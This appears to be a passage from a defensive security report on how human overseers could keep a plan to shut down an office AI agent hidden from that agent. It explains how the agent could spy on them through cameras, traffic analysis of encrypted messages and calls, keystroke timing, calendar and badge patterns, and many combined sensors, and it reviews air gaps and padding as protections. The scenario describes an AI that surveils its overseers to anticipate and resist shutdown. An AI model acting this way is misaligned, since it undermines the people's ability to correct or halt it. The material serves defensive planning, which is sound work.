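For an AI, the hard part is getting a sensor on the line. Controlling an office modem would not be enough, because the modem normally decodes the data in the light and does not measure the reflections. This could become easier if telecom companies install sensing instruments on their own networks. Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks*, review ways to sense and send data over the same fibre. They stress that the results depend on how firmly the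 fibre, its cable and their surroundings are connected. An AI that broke into a telecom company with sensing instruments would not need anyone to attach one, but it would still need a sensitive stretch of fibre near the conversation.

### What cameras already in a building can do

An ordinary camera takes too few pictures per second to follow a voice as the Visual Microphone does. At 25 pictures a second, it can directly capture vibrations only up to 12.5 hertz, while even a deep voice is around 100 hertz. However, many cheap cameras record each picture row by row, so different rows show slightly different moments. Davis and colleagues used this to recover some sound with a consumer camera, but less faithfully than with high-speed video. A wide-angle office camera also shows any one object in much less detail than a camera that researchers have aimed at it.

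An AI that has only the sensors already in an office therefore gains little from the methods that recover sound from a light bulb or a crisp bag. To use them, it would need a person to buy and aim the optics, or access to a building that already had them, such as a laboratory with a high-speed camera. Lip reading and reading a whiteboard need only an ordinary camera with a good enough view. It is easier still to recognise who has entered the room and to notice that they have all stayed for two hours.

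### Keeping out of view

Covering or removing the cameras deals with most of this risk. A cover works even if an AI controls the camera's software, but an on-screen off button may not. Because a cover doesn't block the camera's microphone, it is better to unplug the device and take it out of the room. The four people also need to think about cameras outside the room that can see in through a glass wall, and about the security camera that records them arriving.

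A camera is much less likely to capture a plan written on a single sheet of paper, kept face down when nobody is reading it, than one written on a whiteboard. If the group does use a whiteboard, they should wipe it before uncovering the camera or opening the door.

Windows matter mainly if a person with special equipment might be helping the AI, or if another building's cameras can see in. Nassi and colleagues rate blocking the line of sight, with a curtain or by moving to an inner room, as highly effective against optical eavesdropping. Distance helps less, because a better telescope can make up for it. They also rate a curtain as effective against the laser microphone. But a curtain behind the glass leaves the window pane exposed, and they say a laser can pick up sound from a pane. An inner room without windows avoids this and costs nothing if the office already has one.

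## Timing and traffic: what encrypted messages and routines reveal

An inner room without windows blocks telescopes and lasers, but the four people still have to arrange to meet there. If they use an end-to-end encrypted messenger, an AI monitoring the office network can't read their messages. It may still detect that the head of security's phone sent something short at 09:02 and that three other phones received something of about the same size a moment later. Security researchers use the term traffic analysis for learning from the timing, size and direction of messages without reading them.

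Encryption leaves these details visible because the network needs some of them and hiding the rest takes a lot of extra resources. A network carries data in small packets, and each packet must show its destination to be delivered. Any device that handles the packet can also record when it arrived. According to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), the encryption that websites use produces scrambled data as long as the original plus a constant. An encrypted "yes" is therefore one byte longer than an encrypted "no", unless the software adds extra data to hide the difference.

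The eavesdropper must also be able to observe the traffic as it crosses the network. Microsoft's summary of *Whisper Leak* (2025) lists an internet provider, someone on the local network and someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. An AI agent that checks an office network for intruders would have this access as part of its job. An agent confined to one laptop would normally see only that laptop's traffic.

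### Keystrokes sent one at a time

An engineer may halt an agent by typing commands to a remote computer through SSH, a program that encrypts the connection. Song, Wagner and Tian (2001) pointed out in *Timing Analysis of Keystrokes and Timing Attacks on SSH* that SSH sent each keystroke in its own packet as soon as the user pressed the key. The gaps between packets therefore matched the gaps between key presses.

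Those gaps depend on which keys the person types. The researchers had people type 142 pairs of characters, 30 to 40 times each. Pairs typed with alternate hands took less than 150 milliseconds. Pairs typed with one hand took longer, and those combining a letter and a number took longest. On average, a gap revealed about one bit of information about the pair, enough to halve the number of possibilities.

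Their test system, Herbivore, ranked every possible password by how well it fitted the timing gaps. For ten random eight-character passwords typed by one person, the correct password ranked on average in the top 2.7% of the list, with a median of about 1%. Song and colleagues concluded that timing made the search fifty times faster, cutting it from 65 days to 1.3 on a computer of the time. An unaided search tries half the list on average, so the fiftyfold figure fits the median. The 2.7% average gives a gain of less than twentyfold.

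Herbivore also worked when it was trained on one person's typing and used to guess a password typed by another, but its accuracy varied widely. Across four typists and five passwords, the correct password ranked anywhere from the top 0.1% to the top 62%. All four were touch typists, and the passwords used only 15 different keys. The researchers thought the method might extend to commands and ordinary text, because English is predictable, but they didn't test this.

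A messaging app that sends each message whole doesn't leak keystroke timing, because the packet leaves only after the person has finished typing. An engineer typing at an SSH prompt is at risk, though SSH has since gained a defence.

### Phrases in encrypted calls

If the four people talk by internet call instead, the size of the packets may reveal some of their words. To save bandwidth, some calling software uses more data for complicated sounds than for simple ones, so a vowel usually takes more than an *s*. Encryption preserves this difference in size. Wright, Ballard and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University first used it to identify the language callers were speaking, in *Language Identification of Encrypted VoIP Traffic*, and later to recognise whole phrases, in *Spot me if you can*.

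*Detecting Words and Phrases in Encrypted VoIP Calls* (Schneier, 2011) quotes results from a longer version of that work. On a standard collection of over 2,000 phrases spoken by 630 people, the method was 50% accurate on average and more than 90% accurate for some phrases. It didn't need a recording of the speaker's voice, or even of the words in the phrase.

The method can only spot phrases that the eavesdropper has chosen in advance. It might detect that somebody said "shut it down tonight", but it could not follow the discussion around it. Detecting phrases is also probably easier in recorded test sentences than in conversations where people interrupt one another. The leak exists only where the software varies how much data it uses for each sound. Using the same amount for every sound closes the leak, but the call then uses more data.

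### Topics of chatbot conversations

One of the four might ask another company's chatbot to help draft the halt plan. A chatbot writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually sends each token as soon as it is ready. Like SSH, it therefore produces many small packets, and their sizes and the time between them depend on the text. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 53%.

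McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft asked whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one topic. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Then they trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

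They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of alerts that are right, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier catches. Setting a high threshold for alerts gives high precision and low recall, and lowering it raises recall but reduces precision. The measure averages precision over all levels of recall, so 100% means the classifier could catch every target conversation without a false alarm. A score of 98% does not mean that it sorts 98% of conversations correctly.

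According to the paper's text, 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but its results table shows only 13 at 98.0% or higher and 17 above 97%. Either way, most of the models leaked badly. Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84%, and Amazon's Nova Lite, the least exposed, scored 71%. Random guessing would score about 50%.

The test covered only one topic and used single questions instead of long conversations. Nearly half the recorded traffic was about money laundering, a far larger share than on any real network. But the researchers found that their classifiers improved with more training data, and longer conversations would give an eavesdropper more traffic to analyze.

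McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025 and collected all their results before any of the fixes. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds random text of varying length to each piece of the reply, and Mistral's is similar. Some other providers declined to change anything, and several never answered. Microsoft considers the remaining risk to its own service no longer a practical concern. However, *NetEcho* (2025) reports that the defences in seven common kinds of deployment still let information through.

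More recent work has inferred more kinds of information from traffic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models. Their software used only the encrypted replies to sort questions it had not seen before into six categories, such as code or mathematics, with 67% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on. Using only one agent's traffic, it was right 66.5% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organised.

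Those tests assumed that the eavesdropper already had labelled recordings of every candidate and that the traffic could only come from one of them. *Detecting Shadow AI* explains that the approach requires a point on the network path to record the traffic and separate training for each agent and provider. It also notes that the result is only a probability and doesn't identify the user. An AI that already monitors the network would have the recording point but would still need the training.

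### What an alert is worth

How much an eavesdropper can learn from an alert depends on how rare the target is. In a hypothetical example, an AI monitors 1,000,000 encrypted conversations, of which 100, or 1 in 10,000, concern a shutdown. Its classifier flags all 100, but it also falsely flags some fraction of the other 999,900.

| False alarm rate | Real shutdown conversations flagged | False alarms | Chance that an alert is right |
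|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | about 100 | about 50% |

If a share *p* of conversations concerns a shutdown, and the classifier catches a share *r* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the chance that an alert is right is *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *rp* is about 1 in 10,000 and the false alarm rate is 1%, an AI that acted on every alert would be wrong about 99 times in 100. If the false alarm rate were a hundred times lower, it would still be wrong about half the time.

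McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a mix of 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models, they estimated that every alert would be correct if the eavesdropper aimed to catch only 5% to 20% of the target conversations. If the eavesdropper aimed to catch half, the estimated precision stayed at 100% for eight of those models and fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine.

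That steep fall suggests that the projection rests on little data. If the researchers tested on a fifth of the 11,716 unrelated questions, or about 2,343, a single false alarm would be a rate of 4.27 per 10,000. If the eavesdropper also caught an average of half a target conversation per 10,000, precision would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%, which matches the table's figure for four of the models. A projected precision of 100% would then mean no false alarms in about 2,300 conversations, which isn't enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, an eavesdropper who caught 20% of the targets would be right in only about 2% of alerts. Microsoft calls the estimates projections limited by the volume and variety of its data.

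The rarity of shutdown conversations protects overseers much less if the AI knows whom to watch. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it monitors only the four people during an incident, when 1 in 20 of their conversations concerns a shutdown. Among 10,000 conversations, 500 would be real targets, and a 1% false alarm rate would add 95 false alarms. The same classifier that was almost useless on the whole network would now be right in 84% of its alerts.

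### The pattern around a meeting

A meeting leaves traces that can be read without a classifier. An agent that manages calendars can see that four people have cleared the same two hours, even if the new entry is marked private. Badge records show which doors they went through and when. An agent that books travel can see that the company lawyer, who usually works from another city, has asked for a flight tomorrow morning. No single clue reveals the subject, but each narrows the list of people worth watching.

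Silence can also be a signal, because a phone that is on contacts the network regularly and a gap stands out from that routine. Suppose each of the four people has their phone off for one working hour in a hundred, at random. All four phones would be off in the same hour by chance once in 100 million working hours. Real gaps coincide more often, because colleagues board the same flights and sit in the same basement canteen, but four phones that go silent at 14:00 and return at 16:00 still strongly suggest a meeting.

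As with Wi-Fi, precautions against the agent itself reveal that people have something to hide if they take them only on those occasions. If the overseers revoke the agent's access to their calendars an hour before they meet, the change shows that somebody didn't want it to look. A group chat that goes quiet in the middle of an incident has a similar effect.

### The phones outside the bunker

The best-documented cases of an adversary locating secret meetings come from war. On 16 June 2025, during the war with Israel, Iran's Supreme National Security Council met in a bunker 100 feet below a mountainside in Tehran. Deccan Herald's *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, a reprinted New York Times report, says that only those attending knew the time and place, and that they came in separate cars and carried no phones.

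Israeli jets bombed the entrances soon after the meeting began, killing several guards outside but nobody in the bunker. Iranian officials later concluded that Israel had found the meeting by hacking the phones of the bodyguards waiting outside. Iran's ban on mobile phones had at first applied only to the leaders. After the first day of the war, the authorities extended it to the guards and limited them to walkie-talkies, but according to officials, somebody brought a phone anyway.

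The leaders had followed their own rule, but it failed because it didn't cover the people around them. Their other precautions may have made matters worse. Fearing assassination, Iran had given its senior figures large groups of bodyguards, and an Israeli defence official told the newspaper that "using so many bodyguards is a weakness that we imposed on them".

Iran International reports that the Iranian president's chief of staff has also spoken of the attack on the council, so the strike is not in doubt. The explanation is less certain because it comes from interviews with seven Iranians and nine Israelis, and both sides could have reasons to prefer it. Israel would want to protect any spy who knew about the meeting, and Iranian officials may find careless guards less embarrassing than a traitor. Iran had quietly detained dozens of people on suspicion of spying.

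A second case shows how much an observer can learn from routine. In February 2026 an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, at a scheduled morning meeting. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), which reprints a Financial Times report, says that Israel had been able to access nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras for years. One camera showed where the bodyguards parked. Software compiled files on the guards' addresses, hours, routes to work and usual assignments, forming what intelligence officers call a "pattern of life". On the day of the strike, hacked cameras and phone networks indicated that the meeting was on schedule.

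Here too, traffic and routine were only part of the evidence. The cameras were one of hundreds of sources, and two people familiar with the operation said that the Americans also had a human informant, a more concrete source. An office agent has nothing like these resources, but it doesn't need to hack traffic cameras to learn the four people's habits if it has been reading their calendars and their assistants' calendars for months.

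### Padding, batching and constant traffic

Padding means adding meaningless data so that a packet's length reveals less about its contents. The strongest form makes every packet the same size, but it also wastes the most bandwidth. Random padding uses less bandwidth but gives weaker protection. When McDonald and Bar Or tested Microsoft's version on GPT-4o mini, their classifier's score fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%, partly because padding doesn't hide the timing of packets.

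Batching holds back several tokens and sends them together, which obscures both size and timing but makes the text appear in bursts. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most of the models tested. GPT-4o mini was an exception, at 94.8% after batching, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Microsoft suggests choosing a service that sends the whole reply at once, which is the extreme form of batching and means a longer wait for the first word.

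A third method injects fake packets. It keeps the reply flowing smoothly but doubles or triples the traffic, and it reduced the score for GPT-4o mini only from 98.1% to 93.3%. Pouryousef and colleagues found that the size, timing and grouping of packets carry overlapping information, so a defence that hides only one of them still leaks much of that information.

Sending packets at a constant rate hides the timing of keystrokes. Song and colleagues first considered delaying each keystroke by a random amount of up to half a second, but rejected this because an eavesdropper who recorded the same person logging in 50 times could average away most of the randomness, much as Kuhn averaged copies of a screen. They instead proposed sending a packet every 50 milliseconds, whether or not the user had pressed a key, with the distant computer doing the same in reply. At 64 bytes a packet, this takes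 1,280 bytes a second in each direction, or about 110 megabytes a day, which even a modem of the time could carry.

A widely used version of SSH adopted something similar only 22 years later. OpenSSH's *release 9.5*, from October 2023, sends keystrokes at fixed intervals, 20 milliseconds by default, and adds fake ones for a random time after the last real one. The feature was switched on by default, but a programming error made it useless for about nine months. An observer could still tell which packets held real keystrokes, and the error also broke an older protection for passwords. Solar Designer (2024), a security researcher who had helped to design the older protection, reproduced the developers' notice of the repair in July 2024.

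Both designs stop sending fake traffic once the user has been idle for a while. This saves bandwidth and still hides the rhythm of the typing, but it shows when somebody is at the keyboard. Overseers who want to hide that they are talking at all would need traffic that never stops. That is practical for short text messages, but hiding video calls would mean sending as much data as a call does, day and night.

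### Regular meetings and rules for staff

A meeting held on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is any business, works like constant-rate traffic. If the four people meet every Tuesday at ten, leave their phones in the same place and stay for an hour, an observer learns nothing from seeing them meet again. This works only if uneventful weeks look the same as important ones, so the group has to stay the full hour even when there is nothing to discuss, and the lawyer has to attend every time.

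Fixed meetings take up working time and delay decisions. A one-hour weekly meeting of four people takes 208 working hours a year, and a decision may have to wait almost a week. Meeting for fifteen minutes every working day would take about 250 hours and reduce the longest wait to a weekend. Neither schedule suits an emergency, when the group has to use an emergency channel or accept that an unscheduled meeting will be noticeable.

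Rules about phones and calendars also have to cover everyone whose work touches the meeting, including the assistant who books the room, the driver and the guard at the door. But each extra person who gets special instructions learns that something sensitive is going on, staff without phones are harder to reach, and the walkie-talkies that Iran's guards were supposed to use are themselves radio transmitters. Applying the same rules to every meeting in that room avoids singling one out. Having a rule was not enough for Iran's guards, so somebody also has to check that people follow it, which is easier with fewer people outside the door.

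## How far sensing reaches, and what limits it

If the four people leave their phones outside the meeting room, they have to decide how far away is far enough. US officials faced a similar question in the 1950s and chose 200 feet, without evidence that interception failed beyond that distance. Receivers and software are far better now, but only some interception distances have grown in published experiments, mostly because researchers used better antennas, lenses and transmitters. AI has mainly made poor recordings easier to understand.

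### How signals weaken with distance

When a signal spreads freely from its source, the power *P* that a receiver of a given size picks up falls with the square of the distance *d* (*P* ∝ 1/*d*²). At twice the distance, the signal covers four times the area, so the receiver picks up a quarter of the power. At ten times the distance, it picks up a hundredth, a loss of 20 dB.

A radar signal spreads on the way to the target, and the echo spreads on the way back, so for a small target the received power falls with the fourth power of the distance (*P* ∝ 1/*d*⁴). At ten times the distance, the radar receives a ten-thousandth of the power, a loss of 40 dB.

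Under these rules, a better receiver extends the distance only modestly. A receiver that needs only a tenth of the power can pick up a one-way signal from about 3.2 (√10) times as far away, and a radar echo from about 1.8 times as far.

Sound in open air also follows the one-way rule, and Wang and colleagues note that high pitches fade faster than low ones. A radar that senses speech from the vibrations of a paper bag is therefore limited by two distances, from the talker to the bag and from the bag to the radar. If the bag is far from the talker, it barely vibrates, and moving the radar closer doesn't make it vibrate more.

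The rules assume empty space. Walls weaken a signal further, while a corridor can channel it so that it fades more slowly. The rules are useful for comparing distances, but they can't show that a particular room is safe.

### Where extra range comes from

Eavesdroppers can get a better recording without AI by using a more sensitive detector or a larger antenna or lens. They can also use AI to get more out of an existing recording, with software trained to remove noise or to recognize patterns in language.

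A detector improves when it adds less noise of its own or registers smaller changes. Han and colleagues report in their survey of radio sensing that the smallest movements such systems can measure have shrunk from fractions of a millimetre to micrometres. A larger antenna or lens collects more of the signal, and a directional one also picks up less noise from other directions.

In active sensing, the eavesdropper can also extend the range by transmitting more power. *Injected and Leaked* (2026) describes aiming a radio signal at electronic devices to make them leak information. Raising the power extended the range at which the researchers could recover audible speech from 6 metres to 30. In their formula, doubling the range takes sixteen times the power, as it does for a radar echo. An ordinary office has no such transmitter for an AI to take over.

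Better software can recover much more speech from the same distance. In Han and colleagues' radar experiment, speech-recognition software got 86.8% of words wrong using the raw vibrations, but only 34.2% after a neural network cleaned up the signal and the researchers tuned the recogniser. They tuned only the part that interprets sound, not the part that models language, so the gain from tuning came from adapting the recogniser to radar recordings.

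Knowledge of language can help just as much. In Ayati and colleagues' test, GPT-4o corrected many of the mistakes in text recovered from typing sounds, with no change to the recording.

### From one metre to twenty

In *Reconstruction of the image captured by TempestSDR* (2025), Tuch and Ostertág tested hardware and neural networks separately on signals from video cables. They report that an ordinary antenna could pick up a screen's picture from only about 50 centimetres away, though the poster for the same study, *From Noise to Readable Images*, gives about 1 metre. A directional antenna, with electronics that strengthened the wanted signal and blocked others, extended the distance to about 20 metres, but the pictures were still noisy.

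The researchers ran the 20-metre test along a hallway containing metal and other objects that reflected or absorbed the signal. An unshielded analogue cable connected the screen, and they had designed the antenna for that monitor's signal, so the result doesn't show that someone could read any modern screen from 20 metres. Tuch and Ostertág add that their method doesn't work on digital connections that compress the picture, as the HDMI 2.1 standard allows them to.

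They then trained neural networks on real recordings of 850 screen images, made at various distances and angles with both analogue and digital cables. The better network reduced the character error rate from 86% to 46% on recordings held back for testing. The hardware increased the distance, but they didn't report error rates for each distance, so the study doesn't show how readable the text was at 20 metres.

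The two gains overlap somewhat, because a method's range is the greatest distance at which its result is good enough. Software that makes a faint picture readable therefore extends the range without a change of antenna. Even with good software, though, researchers have not expected to work at long distances. Fernández and colleagues, whose neural network recovered text from HDMI cables, assumed that the eavesdropper would be just behind a wall or would have left a small antenna near the cable.

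### Published distances

Han and colleagues' survey lists 18 systems from 2014 to 2024 that used radio to recover speech or other sound, none from more than 9 metres away. UWHear, a 2020 system, had the longest range but detected only test tones. The four systems from 2024 had ranges between 1 and 5 metres.

Although those distances stayed flat, the systems improved in some other ways. The 2024 systems all tried to recover full speech, while many earlier ones recognised only words from a fixed list. Researchers also moved on from loudspeakers to quieter sources such as headphones. Even so, the survey concludes that limited range and difficulty getting through walls reduce the real-world threat.

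Some sensors already in buildings have a very short range. *HVAC-EAR* (2025) describes recovering speech from the pressure sensors in heating and ventilation systems. The method worked well up to 1.2 metres from the sensor, but speech from farther away was much harder to understand. The method also needed at least 500 readings a second.

The longest screen-reading distance in the table is 80 metres, from an experiment by Meulemeester that Tuch and Ostertág cite. The experiment used two professional antennas and extra amplification to reconstruct a picture. The table also includes a radar experiment on phone earpieces from *mmWave-Whisper* (Basak, Padarthi and Gowda, 2024).

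| Channel | Year and experiment | Source of the signal | Distance | Obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio emissions | 1940s, Bell engineers | Cipher machines | 24 m | Separate buildings | About 75% of the text |
| Radio emissions | Before 2025, Meulemeester | Screen | 80 m | Not stated | Picture reconstructed |
| Radio emissions | 2025, Tuch and Ostertág | Screen with analogue cable | 20 m | Cluttered hallway | Noisy picture |
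| Radio emissions | 2026, Brito and colleagues | Imitation voting machine | 1 m | Masonry wall | Candidate's number readable |
| Radar | 2020, UWHear | Loudspeaker | 9 m | Can work through walls | Test tones only |
| Radar | 2022, mmEve | Phone earpiece | 8 m | None | Speech from a fixed set of sentences |
| Radar | 2024, Basak and colleagues | Phone earpiece | 0.25–1.25 m | Not stated | 44.7% of words right |
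| Radar | 2025, Basak and Gowda | Phone earpiece | 3 m | Not stated | 2% of words right |
| Radar | 2025, Han and colleagues | Loudspeaker, with a film nearby | 4.5 m | None | Speech still intelligible |
| Light | 2014, Davis and colleagues | Loudspeaker beside a crisp bag | About 2 m | None | Speech recovered at 95 dB |
| Light | 2022, Nassi and colleagues | Loudspeaker near a desk lamp | 35 m | Clear view needed | One sentence, rated "fair" |
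| Air pressure | 2025, *HVAC-EAR* | Speech at 60 dB | 1.2 m | Not stated | Intelligible speech |
| Desk vibration | 2026, Okada and colleagues | Typing | 3 m | None | Nearly all the text |

These rows don't form a single trend, because each team chose its own source, loudness, obstacles and measure of success. Some distances mark the point where a method stopped working, such as Brito and colleagues' 1 metre, and others are the farthest the researchers tested, such as Han and colleagues' 4.5 metres.

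Comparing the distances reported in phone-earpiece experiments can be misleading. Between 2024 and 2025, one laboratory raised its stated range from 1.25 to 3 metres, but its system was almost useless at 3 metres. A different team had reported 8 metres in 2022, but with an easier set of sentences.

The 1940s row shows that long distances are not new and that equipment without any AI can work across a street. The Bell engineers read most of a cipher centre's traffic from slightly farther away than Tuch and Ostertág picked up their noisy pictures. This doesn't mean that receivers have failed to improve, because the old machines may have radiated more strongly than a video cable.

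The range of Wi-Fi sensing has grown more clearly. A typist's fingers disturb nearby radio signals, and in 2015 a system called WiKey used those disturbances to recognise keystrokes on a laptop from 30 centimetres away. According to Han and colleagues' survey, in 2023 WiKI-Eve inferred what people typed on phones from up to 10 metres away.

That increase probably came mainly from using a different signal. WiKI-Eve read the unencrypted beamforming replies that a phone sends to its access point. The phone measures how typing disturbs the Wi-Fi signal and sends the measurement as a digital message, which stays accurate as long as a receiver can decode it. Machine learning helped the system adapt to new surroundings, but a faint radio echo would not have carried the same detail over 10 metres. Overseers who type a plan on a phone should therefore turn off its Wi-Fi first, even if no microphone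 is near.

### What processing cannot add

Software can't improve a recording without limit. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, set out the principle that applies here. Let *Y* be what somebody said, *X* the recording, and *Z* whatever a program computes from the recording alone. Then

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*),

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, no processing can add information about the source that the recording lacks.

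Suppose an overseer says "server fourteen", and the recording has lost everything that distinguishes "fourteen" from "forty". No program can tell from the recording alone which number the overseer said. An AI could still work it out if it already knew that the office has only twenty servers.

Cleaning up a recording can help real listeners, who don't use all the information in it. The inequality seems to imply otherwise because it assumes an ideal listener who does. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted message, which formally contains as much information as the readable version, although a person can use only the readable one. Decrypting the message makes the information usable without adding any.

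Turgeman and Tirer proved a similar result for software that sorts data into two classes. Their classifier estimates the average of each class from examples, which makes the estimates imperfect when examples are limited, and assigns each new item to the nearer average. They proved that discarding the parts of the data that don't help separate the classes reduces the expected errors for any finite number of examples. Less intuitively, the largest relative improvement was greater when the classes were already easy to tell apart. If the same holds for eavesdropping, clean-up would help least with the faint signals at the edge of a sensor's range, but their proof covers only a simplified mathematical case.

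Better AI can extend a sensor's range only by extracting information that older software missed. Once software has extracted all the usable information in a recording, only a better recording will help. Overseers can't tell how close today's software is to that limit, so a muffled recording may become intelligible later, but no future software can recover words that never reached a sensor.

### Fluent text that nobody said

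A generative model can produce speech even when the recording contains too little information to recover what was said. It combines evidence from the recording with patterns of speech it learned in training, and when the evidence is weak, the output depends mostly on those patterns. *LIFT-SE* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that heavy noise or echo can make such a model produce speech that is fluent but wrong. The output still sounds natural because the model learned those patterns from other recordings.

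Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation*, tested speech enhancement on 913 recordings of people reading aloud. They added noise that ranged from about a third to about three times the strength of the voice. Speech-recognition software got 12.0% of the words wrong in the noisy recordings, and 33.6% wrong after UniSE, a generative system, had cleaned them up. Yet a program that predicts how natural speech sounds to people gave UniSE's output 4.01 out of 5, higher than the 3.47 it gave the original clean speech.

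A generative system can also make a recording more accurate. Wang, Tan and colleagues built one that reduced the errors to 7.1%. They trained it to extract the same features from noisy speech as from clean speech, which gave the generator better evidence to work from.

*PASE* (2025) reports that generative systems invent words much more often when the noise is strong, and that researchers mostly test these systems under easier conditions. An eavesdropper would most want AI's help at the edge of a sensor's range, where the signal is weak compared with the noise, so a clear transcript from that distance may be largely invented. To demonstrate a longer range, developers therefore need to compare the transcript with what people said, since volunteers' ratings of sound quality can't reveal the mistakes.

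Overseers shouldn't count on such errors for protection. An AI might miss a real plan, but it might also mishear a muffled conversation about the budget as a decision to shut it down, and act on that mistake.

### Many weak sensors at once

The data-processing inequality limits an AI to the information in all its recordings combined, so a second sensor can supply what the first one missed. In the simplest case, where *N* sensors pick up the same signal equally well and their noise is independent, combining their readings improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 10 × log₁₀(*N*) dB. Four sensors gain 6 dB, which makes up for doubling the distance under the one-way rule, and a hundred gain 20 dB, which makes up for increasing it tenfold.

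Real sensors rarely do so well. Some are too far away to pick up anything, and several may record the same background noise, such as an air conditioner. Combining recordings also can't recover speech if none of them contains any. When Wang and colleagues combined radar reflections from several objects on a table, they got clearer speech than from the best single object, but their ability to tell speakers apart stopped improving after three objects.

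Different kinds of sensor can make up for each other's weaknesses. *A Survey of mmWave-based Human Sensing* (2023) describes Wavoice, which combines a microphone with radar to recognise speech in noisy places. The microphone's noisy recording helps the radar find the speaker's throat and fills in sounds that the radar misses. Razlighi and colleagues found a similar benefit when they added lip movements to noisy speech. In both experiments, researchers chose a few sensors and set them up to work together.

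An AI could in principle monitor a whole building, reading the laptops, cameras, access points and ventilation sensors all day and checking which of them picked up something useful. People's time used to limit this kind of work. The Bell engineers spent hours extracting the text from a single recording. Software can run continuously, and running it on another sensor may take very little extra effort.

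We can only infer from separate results that an AI could follow a conversation this way. None of these teams tested whether an AI could combine a building full of ordinary devices to understand people talking. The closest real case, Israel's tracking of Iranian leaders, revealed when and where people met, but it relied on a state's intelligence services.

Collecting the data could also expose the AI. Fakih and colleagues say that one method of recovering speech from rapid images is easy to discover because it needs 17.5 megabits a second. The sensor in Lamphone needs only 48 kilobits a second. An AI that copied high-speed data from dozens of devices to one place would create traffic that a network administrator might notice. That traffic would attract less attention if the devices already sent the AI their data as part of its job.

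Long range also matters less when there are many sensors, because one is more likely to be close to the conversation. Halving the distance to a talker gains 6 dB, as much as combining four equally distant sensors. Listing every device in the room and just outside it is therefore more useful to the four people than asking how far away a telescope can work.

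## Air gaps: what they stop and how they have been crossed

The laptop on which the halt plan was retyped is in the room and has no network connection, so the office agent has no obvious way to read it. Security engineers call this separation an air gap. NIST's glossary adds that two systems separated by an air gap have no physical connection, and that people move any data between them by hand. Data can therefore still cross an air gap, and attackers have mostly got across by exploiting what people carry.

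### Isolating the AI or isolating the plan

Overseers can air-gap the AI, or leave it connected and keep their plan on a machine it can't reach.

Isolating the AI protects more, because an AI on an isolated network can't read the office mail or break into a camera elsewhere in the building. It still has access to any microphone or camera on its own network, whatever information people bring in, and what it learned in training. Many AI systems also can't do their jobs in isolation. The four people's agent manages calendars and chat, so air-gapping it would amount to halting it.

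Isolating the plan requires only an air-gapped laptop, and the AI agent can go on working. But this protects only what is on that laptop, and it doesn't limit what the agent can do. A microphone in the room can still pick up the typing, and the screen still gives off radio waves that can reveal what it displays. The protection also ends as soon as somebody copies the plan to a USB drive and prints it from an office computer.

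### How people maintain an air gap

The first step is to use separate hardware. A laptop used online for years may already contain malware, and one with its Wi-Fi switched off in software still has a radio that malware could switch back on. New equipment may be compromised too. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) lists supply-chain tampering, insiders and infected USB drives among the ways attackers have got into isolated networks.

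The next step is to control removable media. In its general catalogue of security controls for computer systems, NIST tells organisations to restrict such media and to ban portable drives that have no identifiable owner. The ban stops people from plugging in a drive they found in the car park, but it doesn't help when a trusted employee's own drive has picked up malware from a connected computer.

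Organisations that move a lot of data can use a one-way link, which NIST's catalogue also covers. The hardware has no return path. To protect a secret, the link should only let data in. Malware can still enter through the link, but it needs another way to send the secret out. The four people can get a similar effect by reading a printed page and typing what they need into the laptop.

Updates are a weak point because an isolated computer doesn't receive them automatically. Somebody has to carry them in, which creates a route for malware, or leave known flaws unrepaired. The security company ESET (2021) counted more than ten critical flaws that Microsoft had fixed within a decade just in how Windows handles shortcut files. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas said that air gapping doesn't stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or careless habits. For a laptop that holds one document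 and never accepts a drive, going without updates is probably less risky than carrying them in.

Maintenance brings in outsiders with their own tools. NIST's catalogue calls for checking diagnostic software for malicious code before use, and for supervising technicians who lack the necessary authorisation. Secrets can also leak if somebody sends the laptop away for repair with the plan still on its disk.

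The other steps all depend on controlling physical access. Anyone left alone with the laptop for a few minutes may be able to copy the plan or install software. The overseers can lock the laptop in a safe between meetings, but they still have to trust everyone who can open the safe.

### How attackers have crossed real air gaps

The most famous case is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010. It sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control systems had no internet connection. Investigators generally believe it got in on a USB drive. It exploited a Windows flaw that let malicious code run from a USB drive without any action by the user, and ESET calls this the best-known flaw of its kind. Investigators widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has admitted it.

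An air gap can block an attacker's commands, but it doesn't stop software that already contains the instructions it needs. Stuxnet was built this way, so it could run without outside control. It also showed the plant's operators normal readings while it damaged the machines.

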